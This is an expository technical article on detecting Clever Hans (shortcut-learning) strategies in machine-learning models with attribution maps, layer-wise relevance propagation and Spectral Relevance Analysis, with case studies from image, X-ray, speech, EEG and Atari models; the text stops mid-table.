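# Detecting Clever Hans strategies by inspecting and clustering attribution maps

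## Clever Hans predictors and attribution maps

Clever Hans was a German horse in the early 1900s that seemed able to read and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none, but in 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was taking his cue from the person who asked the question. Machine-learning researchers now use the name for models that get the right answer by relying on something that merely happens to accompany it. One common tool for detecting such models is the attribution map, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output.

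In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes varying one condition at a time. When he showed the horse cards with numerals, 98% of the answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. The cue was an unintentional movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and got 14.

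Ordinary demonstrations were unlikely to expose this, because the questioner normally knew the answer and stood where the horse could see him. Repeating them would only have made people more confident in the horse. Tests of machine-learning models often have the same flaw, because they also leave unintended cues available.

### Spurious cues and data groups

A Clever Hans strategy reaches correct predictions by relying on a spurious cue instead of the features the task is about. A spurious cue, which some papers call a confounder or an artefact, is an input feature that correlates with the label in the available data but has no valid connection to the task. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes what has become the standard example, an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag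 in the corner of the photograph.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition. It starts with a task that maps input features to a target, and a subset of those features on which a solution is supposed to rely. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset is spurious, even if it is perfect. A model takes a shortcut, also called Clever Hans behaviour, when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

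On this definition, whether a cue is spurious depends on what people want the model to do. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so the correlation between background and bird type exists in the world, not just in a badly collected dataset. It is spurious only because the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the task were to classify by habitat, plumage would be the spurious cue instead. Other spurious correlations come from sampling, for example when all the waterbird pictures happen to be by one photographer, who signs every picture. In both cases, the data alone cannot show that a cue is spurious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that this judgment ultimately requires domain expertise.

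Models pick up these cues because ordinary training rewards correct labels on average, regardless of how the model arrives at them. If the cue is simpler to learn or less noisy than the intended features, the model tends to learn the cue. A large network can also memorise the few training examples in which the cue is missing, and so reach a perfect training score without learning much about the task.

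A data group consists of the samples that share both a class label and the presence or absence of the spurious cue. With two classes and one cue, there are four groups: horse pictures with a tag, horse pictures without one, other pictures with a tag, and other pictures without one. When the cue and label nearly always occur together, two of these groups can be very small. A minority group is one of these small groups, in which the usual link between cue and label does not hold.

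### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and measure accuracy on it. This helps detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it does little to detect a Clever Hans strategy, because the held-out part comes from the same collection and usually contains the same cue in the same proportions.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares ways to correct Clever Hans predictors. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to tell healthy tissue from tissue with breast cancer metastases, using microscope images from two hospitals. Images from one hospital had a pink tint, and images from the other were more purple. Delzer and Bender selected the images so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous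 samples from the other. The classifier scored 99.0% on validation data with the same imbalance, but 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and tissue type.

A classifier that relied only on the tint would score 50% on the balanced set, because it would get both majority groups right and both minority groups wrong. The observed 55.3% is close to that. Validation accuracy was still 99.0% because only four of the 200 validation images broke the link between hospital and diagnosis, two in each minority group. The classifier's accuracy was zero in one of these groups, so its only two mistakes were the two images in that group. A developer who saw 99.0% would have little reason to check which two images were misclassified.

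Two other measures show the failure. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in each data group, and worst group accuracy is the lowest of them. On the balanced tissue images, the average was 55.3% and the worst was 9.2%. The drop is partly this large because Delzer and Bender imposed the 98% imbalance themselves, but such an imbalance is fairly realistic. One hospital might mostly screen healthy people while another treats cancer patients, and their equipment might colour the slides differently.

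Group accuracies require someone to know the groups. Delzer and Bender could balance their test set because they knew that the hospital mattered, but a developer who has never thought about the tint cannot balance for it.

Speech classifiers can have the same problem. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) audited five collections of clinical speech recordings. They trained classifiers only on the stretches where their software detected no speech, and compared them with classifiers trained on whole recordings. In TORGO, a collection for detecting the speech disorder dysarthria, classifiers using one standard set of acoustic features reached an F1 score of 0.90 on silence and 0.82 on full audio. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.) TORGO has only 15 speakers, though, and about a fifth of them were held out for testing, so the score rests on roughly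 three people. Every speaker in UCLASS stutters, which leaves no diagnosis to predict, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted the recording site instead and reached 0.89 from silence. On the raw recordings of MDVR-KCL, a Parkinson's collection, however, classifiers did clearly worse on silence than on full audio, at 0.59 against 0.74 with the features used for TORGO.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that the effect is also widespread in models that learn to flag unusual data without labels, and attributes it more to the models' structure than to the data.

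Silence clearly carries information about the label in some of the speech collections, but one has to examine a classifier trained on whole recordings to find out whether it uses that information.

### Attribution maps and layer-wise relevance propagation

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one of a model's outputs. For an image, the parts are usually pixels, and researchers draw the scores as a heatmap with the same shape as the image. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses red for pixels that count towards a class and blue for pixels that count against it. If the support for a classifier's "horse" output comes mostly from a corner containing a copyright tag, the heatmap highlights that corner.

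There are many ways to compute the scores. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. An attribution map computed with LRP is a relevance map. A neural network works upwards through layers, each neuron combining signals from the neurons below it, until it produces an output score. LRP goes the other way. It starts with the score, divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. The rule for one step is

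$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ in the upper layer has already received, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ in the lower layer to neuron $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the connection weight.

Suppose an upper neuron has relevance 8 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below. The contributions sum to 4, so the first neuron gets three quarters of the relevance, or 6, and the second gets the remaining 2. A lower neuron usually feeds several upper ones, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. If the first neuron also receives 5 from other upper neurons, its relevance is 11, which it divides among the neurons below it in the same way.

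The 6 and the 2 add up to the original 8. This is the conservation property, and it holds through the whole network: the relevances of all the pixels sum to the output score,

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

LRP relevance can be summed over any region of the map. If the relevance of a copyright tag's pixels sums to 6 and the horse score is 10, LRP attributes 60% of the score to the tag.

Negative contributions can inflate the relevance values. Suppose the same neuron, with relevance 8, receives contributions of 3 and −2. They sum to 1, so the basic rule passes back 24 and −16, which still total 8. A variant called the ε-rule reduces this inflation by increasing the size of the denominator by a constant. With a constant of 1, the neuron passes back 12 and −8, and half of the relevance is lost. Another variant counts only positive contributions and passes back 8 and 0. All of these are forms of LRP,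 and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants for different models and layers. A relevance map therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on the model.

### How gradient methods differ

Sensitivity analysis, an older approach, uses the gradient to score each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. A common version squares the partial derivative, $R_p = (\partial f / \partial x_p)^2$. The resulting scores can differ completely from LRP scores, even though the two methods sound similar.

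*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) compares decomposition with sensitivity analysis on a linear classifier, whose output is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. Decomposition gives each pixel the score $x_p w_p$, the term it added to the output. Sensitivity analysis gives it $w_p^2$, which does not depend on the pixel's value. For example, if two pixels have values 3 and 0 and weights 1 and 2, the output is 3. Decomposition scores the pixels 3 and 0, while sensitivity analysis scores them 1 and 4, even though the second pixel added nothing to the output.

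*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that, for an image of a car, sensitivity analysis identifies what would make it more or less of a car, while decomposition identifies what makes it a car at all. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph of a partly hidden rooster. A sensitivity map can highlight the pixels that cover the bird, because changing them in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. This matters when looking for spurious cues, since a bright corner on a sensitivity map may mean that a tag there would change the prediction, even if the image has no tag.

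Several widely used methods build on the raw gradient. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradient maps, which removes much of the speckle. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input, then multiplies the result by the difference between the input and the baseline. Grad-CAM weights each channel in a late layer of an image network by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, then combines the channels into a coarse heatmap.

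### Three views of what maps can find

Researchers disagree about how much attribution maps help someone who does not yet know what is wrong with a model. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that reading the maps exposes cheating that accuracy figures do not show, and that a few well-chosen examples can be enough to judge whether a model solves its task in a valid way.

The same paper also argues that only grouping a whole dataset's maps exposes Clever Hans strategies at scale. Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and Delzer and Bender add that many of them may look sound even when the model relies on a spurious cue, because not every input contains the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the maps so that a person only has to inspect a few groups.

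Sceptics argue that maps seldom reveal a cue nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on planted cues and found that people who did not know about a cue could not reliably detect it from the explanations. They argue that maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but are a poor way to form one. Their experiments covered gradient-based maps, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but not LRP or SpRAy.

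## Finding spurious cues by reading attribution maps one at a time

A single attribution map can suggest a specific, testable explanation for a prediction. For example, someone who sees relevance on a copyright tag can remove the tag and check whether the prediction changes. Researchers have found unexpected cues this way in photographs, X-rays and brain recordings.

### The procedure

Published inspections mostly follow the same steps, starting with the choice of samples. A Clever Hans strategy produces correct predictions, so looking only at the model's mistakes is not enough. It also helps if the samples differ from one another. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) asked people to choose between two text classifiers, one of which relied more on cues such as author names. Each participant saw LIME explanations for six documents. Participants chose the better classifier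 more often when the six documents covered many of the important features than when the researchers picked them at random. LIME hides parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

Next, the inspector chooses which output to explain. An image classifier gives each class a score, and each score has its own map. To find out why a model sees a horse in a picture of a horse and rider, the inspector has to explain the "horse" score, even if the "person" score is higher. The same applies to models that answer questions. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how asking a radiology model about a collapsed lung and asking it about rib fractures produce different maps of the same X-ray.

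Comparing the strength of a cue in two maps requires the same colour scale for both. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each of their Atari maps by its largest absolute value. This makes every map easy to read, but the strongest pixel always gets the full colour, whether its relevance is 6 or 0.06. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses a shared scale for a set of retrained models by fixing the scale of each panel to the map of the original model.

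The inspector then looks for relevance that keeps appearing away from the object. One odd map could be an accident, but the same bright corner in several maps suggests a strategy. Averaging the maps of a class can make such a pattern easier to see. A map may highlight the cue's usual location even when the cue is missing. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned to recognise cars by a small white square in the top-left corner of every training image of a car. On images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. An inspector who finds an empty corner highlighted should therefore check what other images have there.

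So far, the inspector only has a hypothesis, which they can test by editing images and measuring how the horse score changes. If the model relies on a tag, removing the tag should lower the score, and adding it to a picture without a horse should raise it. Any edit can disturb a model, so a good test also includes edits of the same size elsewhere in the image for comparison. For microscope images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also recommends comparing maps with experts' annotations and checking that they stay stable when the stain or scanner changes.

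### The source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector model, an older method that summarises the statistics of many small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

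They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a model ranks images that contain an object above those that do not, with 100 as a perfect score. Over all 20 classes, the neural network averaged 72.12 and the Fisher vector model 59.99. The difference was larger for dogs, at 76.17 to 42.28. For horses, however, the two models seemed about equally good, with 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector model.

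The network's relevance maps highlighted mostly the horse and rider, but on some images the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted mostly a small tag in the lower left corner naming the source of the photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the data and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse images. The tagged pictures came from the same horse-themed website, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

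Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer detected a horse. The strong relevance in the corner disappeared, while the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's prediction and map hardly changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it classified the edited one as a horse.

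The edits covered only a few images, but results from the whole test set also suggest that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. It found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged images than in untagged ones, while the share the network found differed little between the two. Tagged and untagged photographs may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone would not show that the tag was responsible, but together with the edits it makes a strong case.

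The tag cannot explain all of the model's success, because about four fifths of the horse images lack one. Many of those images are of riding competitions, and their maps show high relevance on the hurdles. Later, clustering the maps separated the images with tags from those with hurdles.

The Fisher vector model's design probably made the tag easier to use. The model computes separate statistics for the whole image and seven parts of it, so a tag that always appears near the same corner affects the same few numbers. The network had the advantage of training on related ImageNet classes, such as zebras and sorrel horses. The two models also trained on different editions of PASCAL VOC, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

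### Boats, water and the outside-inside ratio

In the maps for boats, the Fisher vector model gave high relevance to water in the lower part of the image, while the network gave it to the outline of the boat. The Fisher vector model even gave some boats negative relevance, because they hid the water behind them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues showed both models a shipwreck on land, the network's map still had positive relevance along the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector model's map showed strong evidence against "boat", and the model predicted "aeroplane" instead.

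To measure this for whole classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the rectangles that PASCAL VOC's annotators had drawn around each object. Their outside-inside ratio compares the average positive relevance outside these rectangles with the average inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

$P_{\text{out}}$ contains the pixels with positive relevance outside the rectangles, and $P_{\text{in}}$ contains those inside. If the average relevance is 0.3 outside and 0.1 inside, the ratio is 3, so a background pixel with positive relevance counts on average three times as much as one on the object. Dividing by the number of pixels keeps a large background from raising the ratio merely by its size.

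For most classes, the ratio was much higher for the Fisher vector model than for the network. "Boat" and "aeroplane" stood out because the Fisher vector model scored well on both (70.88 and 79.08) while relying heavily on the background. This suggests that the model would do badly on boats in dry dock, which the benchmark rarely shows.

A high ratio does not always mean that a cue is spurious. The network also had high ratios for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together. If the network relies partly on a nearby table to recognize a chair, some of the relevance falls outside the chair's rectangle. A low ratio can also be misleading, because a tag that overlaps the rectangle counts as part of the object, and a small tag in the background can have little effect on the average if many other background pixels have weak positive relevance. The ratio can help in deciding which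 classes to inspect, but the maps are still needed to identify the cue.

### Pinball and Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied neural networks that play Atari games. Each network takes the last four frames as input and estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. LRP then divides the estimate for the chosen action among the pixels.

Their Video Pinball agent scored better than human players, but its maps put no relevance on the flippers, which are supposed to keep the ball in play. The agent controlled the ball only by nudging the table. At first, relevance lay on the ball and on a pipe at the top right. The agent sent the ball through this pipe four times to earn an extra ball, and relevance also appeared on the icons that counted the passes. After the fourth pass, relevance moved to a pipe at the top left, and the agent bounced the ball through it repeatedly to collect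 points. It never nudged the table hard enough to incur the game's tilt penalty.

Nudging earns points in this version of the game, so it is not a spurious cue in the sense used for the horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues call it a game loophole. It would probably fail on a physical pinball machine, because the machine would register a tilt after a few strong movements. A log of the agent's actions would also have revealed the nudging, but the maps showed which parts of the table the agent was using as it played.

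For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, they measured how the attribution maps changed during training. They trained six networks for 200 epochs each, with 100,000 updates per epoch, and saved each network after every epoch. They then computed maps for all the saved networks on the same frames, 500 from early in a game and 500 from late in it. Using the same frames let them compare all the networks on late-game situations, which the weaker ones would rarely have reached in their own games.

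Their measure was relative relevance:

$$r = \frac{R_{\text{obj}} / R_{\text{all}}}{A_{\text{obj}} / A_{\text{all}}}$$

The ratio $r$ is the object's share of the relevance in the frame divided by its share of the frame's area. If the ball's region covers 1% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance, $r$ is 10. A value of 1 means that the object receives relevance in proportion to its size.

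Relative relevance rose first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. After roughly 40 epochs, the networks began trying to dig tunnels through the sides of the wall, which let the ball bounce around above the bricks and score quickly. Relevance on the tunnel region rose until about epoch 80 and then stayed almost constant. Gradient maps of the same networks did not respond to the tunnel. A smaller network, which never played at human level, learned to follow the ball, but its relevance did not shift to the tunnel.

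The Breakout curves show when each strategy developed, and averaging over six runs makes it less likely that the order was a fluke. But the curves track only the three regions the researchers defined in advance. If a network had relied on something else, a person would have had to notice it in the maps before the curves could track it.

### Huskies and wolves

The horse case shows that experts can discover a cue by reading maps. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier tested whether explanations help other people do this. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

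The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. The students then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the image regions that influenced each prediction. Afterwards, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

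The effect is large for such a small study, but the explanations may not account for all of it. Everyone saw the pictures and answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group had a second look without explanations. The two mistakes also suggested that the model relied on snow, which 12 students had noticed before seeing any explanation. Later user studies have tested less obvious cues without telling participants about them.

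Ribeiro and colleagues also had people without machine-learning training correct a text classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, partly by using headers and author names. In each round, participants looked at ten examples with explanations and marked words the classifier should not use, which only required recognising that a word had nothing to do with religion. Participants spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and over three rounds the resulting classifiers became better at sorting websites from outside the original collection.

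### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied the full procedure to a medical task. They assembled training data the way many developers did early in the pandemic. Their COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many taken from figures in scientific papers. The images without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. Classifiers trained on this data did well on new images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

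DeGrave and colleagues made the maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using a single baseline. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. In other images, they highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders. The letters had different styles in the two collections, and the shoulders tended to be higher in the COVID-19 images.

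They tested the markers by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the second, multiplying the odds by about a million. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the reported p-values, none had as large an effect on the first image, and only four did on the second. Moving the shoulders in an image without COVID-19 up to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

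This is a better test than the edits to the horse pictures because the random patches rule out the possibility that any edit of that size would have changed the prediction as much. But the figures come from individual images, so they do not show how often a marker determines the diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing a classifier at another hospital is not enough to rule out spurious cues. Some cues, such as the patient's position in the image, can correlate with the diagnosis at both hospitals, so a classifier that relies on them would still pass the external test.

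Reading the maps still requires medical judgment, and people can disagree. DeGrave and colleagues treated relevance on the outline of the heart as suspicious because radiologists do not routinely use it to assess COVID-19. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a later comparison of such classifiers, counts the margins of the heart among the clinically relevant regions. Its finer gradient maps also highlighted tubes, wires and annotations more clearly than the coarser Grad-CAM maps did, but the paper describes these features only as possible shortcuts.

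### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to a particular task. If the foundation model relies on a spurious cue, the adapted models may rely on it too. Checking for such cues requires a different kind of attribution map, because many foundation models have no class score to explain. They turn each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar lists count as similar.

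Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used an extension of LRP called BiLRP to explain these similarities. The similarity of images $x$ and $x'$ is the dot product of their lists, $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle$, and BiLRP divides it among pairs of features, one from each image:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

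For each number $k$ in the list, LRP produces one map per image. BiLRP multiplies every score in the first map by every score in the second, then adds up the products for each pair of patches over all $k$. If a patch in one image has relevance 2 and a patch in the other has relevance 3 for the same $k$, that $k$ adds 6 to the pair's total. A high total means the two patches together make the images similar.

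Kauffmann and colleagues applied this method to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, using X-rays from the same two public sources as DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset. In the pairs of COVID-19 images they show, the similarity came from text that appeared on both X-rays. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified all 45 test images from the US hospital correctly, but labelled 10 of the 25 healthy images from the online collection (40%) as COVID-19. The sample is small, but these errors fit what the maps suggest, because text cannot separate sick from healthy patients when it appears on images of both. Kauffmann and colleagues could find the text in the maps without knowing the source of each image.

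The general-purpose model CLIP, from which PubMedCLIP derives, also responded to text. For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed much of the similarity to a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues then added a logo to every picture in a task with eight kinds of truck, so that the logo no longer helped to tell the trucks apart. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Classifiers built on two other foundation models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, whose maps had shown relevance on the truck itself, lost at most 0.3 points. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%.

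For pictures of fish, the attribution maps of all three models highlighted the people in the picture. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. The accuracy of an ordinary supervised network fell by only two percentage points.

Ordinary maps were less informative for a model that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each image with pictures of intact products. They highlighted the defects but also a lot of irrelevant background. Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the relevance among coarse and fine image patterns as well as among pixels, and found that the background relevance came mostly from very fine patterns. Switching to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths such patterns away, raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly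 Detection* had already reported such flaws, so the results on image foundation models are newer.

In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) applied a version of LRP to LaBraM, a foundation model for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They first checked the method on a task with a known answer, detecting heartbeats in the recordings. As expected, the relevance lay at the electrode closest to the heart.

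Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues then adapted LaBraM to predict whether a person was closing, or imagining closing, the left or right fist. Only two of five fine-tuned models did much better than chance on new people, with a balanced accuracy above 70%. In the three that failed, relevance concentrated around the eyes, probably because the experiment showed a target on the left or right of the screen and people's eyes moved towards it. Even in the two successful models, relevance lay closer to brain regions associated with eye movements than to those for the hands. The researchers conclude that these models may also be using eye movements.

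These maps are harder to interpret than maps of photographs. Most people can see that a copyright notice is not part of a horse, but judging whether an electrode is in the wrong place takes specialist knowledge, and neighbouring electrodes can pick up several signals. The colours also reversed between some training runs while the pattern stayed the same, so the researchers had to compare the strength of the relevance and ignore its sign. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues acknowledge that their maps remain ambiguous and that reading them by eye, as they did, is open to subjective bias.

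### Time and coverage

Lapuschkin and colleagues find reading attribution maps one at a time too laborious for large datasets. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) describes a similar problem with inspecting maps of tissue images, and adds that different readers reach different conclusions. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues expect checking a model's strategies to remain research-intensive.

The rarer the cue, the more maps a person has to read to find it. The source tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse images, so someone who opened ten of them at random would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. For a cue that appears in 1% of a class, the chance would be below 10%. The reader would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing such a cue, and might still dismiss a single odd map as an accident.

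## How Spectral Relevance Analysis groups attribution maps

Clustering attribution maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) should help most with finding rare cues. A cue that appears in 1% of a class of 1,300 images affects only 13 of them, but if the model responds to it in much the same way each time, the maps for those 13 images look alike and can form their own cluster.

### The case for analysing a whole dataset

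Reading every map is slow, and people tend to look at the object a picture is supposed to show. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that this habit may be why nobody had noticed the source tags on the horse photographs.

It takes less work to look for classes on which two models perform differently. When Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their Fisher vector model with their neural network, birds, dogs and sheep stood out because the network was much better on them. Horses, boats and aeroplanes did not stand out, even though the Fisher vector model relied on tags, water and sky to recognise them.

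Another test compared how many horses each model found in pictures with and without particular features. This method requires someone to name the features first, and its results can mislead. Both models seemed to depend on hurdles, but the network's maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, so the network's result probably reflected the horse's pose.

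Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, point out that methods for measuring how much a model uses a chosen concept can only test features that someone has already thought of.

### From relevance maps to a graph

The 2019 version of SpRAy handles one class at a time. For horses, it first computes an LRP map of the "horse" score for every test image that contains a horse.

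The next step makes the maps the same size. The Fisher vector model accepts images of any shape, so its maps also vary in shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 × 20 grid over each map and added up the relevance in each cell (sum-pooling). This turns each map into a list of 400 numbers and preserves its total relevance. A coarse grid speeds up the later steps and makes small shifts in position matter less. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave qualitatively similar results.

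*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a more general form of the method, in which integrated gradients or any other explanation method can replace LRP. This version also normalises each map before clustering. Normalisation matters for LRP because the relevances add up to the output score, so two maps with the same pattern could otherwise be far apart just because the model was more confident about one of the images.

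SpRAy then measures the Euclidean distance between every pair of maps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their 400 numbers. It links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k = \log(n)$ for $n$ maps. For 1,300 maps, the natural logarithm is about 7.2, which rounds up to 8. The links form a matrix $W$:

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if map } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of map } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

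These links can be one-sided. An unusual map still has $k$ nearest neighbours, but each of those neighbours may have $k$ other maps that are closer. SpRAy makes the graph symmetric by replacing $w_{ij}$ with $\max(w_{ij}, w_{ji})$, so two maps are linked if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried weighting the links by distance, but this changed the results little.

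### The Laplacian and its eigenvalues

At this point the clusters exist only as patterns in a large table of links. Spectral clustering finds them with linear algebra. The degree of a map is its number of links, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, and the degree matrix $D$ has these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the links gives the graph Laplacian:

$$L = D - W$$

An eigenvector $v$ of $L$ assigns one number to each map. If $v$ has length 1, its eigenvalue is

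$$\lambda = v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{links } i\text{–}j} (v_i - v_j)^2.$$

The eigenvalue is therefore small when linked maps have similar numbers. If a cluster has no links to the rest, we can give every map in it the same number and every other map zero. No two linked maps then differ, so the sum is zero. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clusters. There is always at least one zero eigenvalue, because giving all maps the same number also makes the sum zero.

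Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form,

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2},$$

which adjusts for how many links each map has. Its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, which makes it easier to compare classes with different numbers of images.

### An example with six maps

Suppose a class has six maps. In A, B and C, the relevance lies on the horse, and in D, E and F it lies on a tag in the corner. The logarithm of 6 is about 1.8, so $k$ is 2. If each map's two nearest neighbours are the other two of its kind, the graph consists of two separate triangles. Every map has degree 2, and the unnormalised Laplacian is

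$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros correspond to the two triangles.

If C also has some relevance on the tag, its two nearest neighbours become B and D. A is no longer among C's nearest neighbours, but C is still among A's, so the symmetric graph keeps the link between A and C and gains one between C and D. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is zero because the graph is now in one piece. The second eigenvalue, which is smaller when the two halves are more weakly connected, is still close to zero.

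The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.44 also shows which maps belong to each half. When it is scaled so that its largest entry is 1, its entries for maps A to F are 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1. The entries are positive for the triangle A, B, C and negative for the triangle D, E, F, and they are closest to zero for C and D, the two maps that connect the triangles.

An eigengap is a jump between successive eigenvalues. Here the jump from 0.44 to 3 comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two clusters. The gap shrinks as more links are added between the triangles. The rows for two and three links assume that each new link joins a different pair of maps.

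| Links between the triangles | Eigenvalues of $L$ | Gap after the second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
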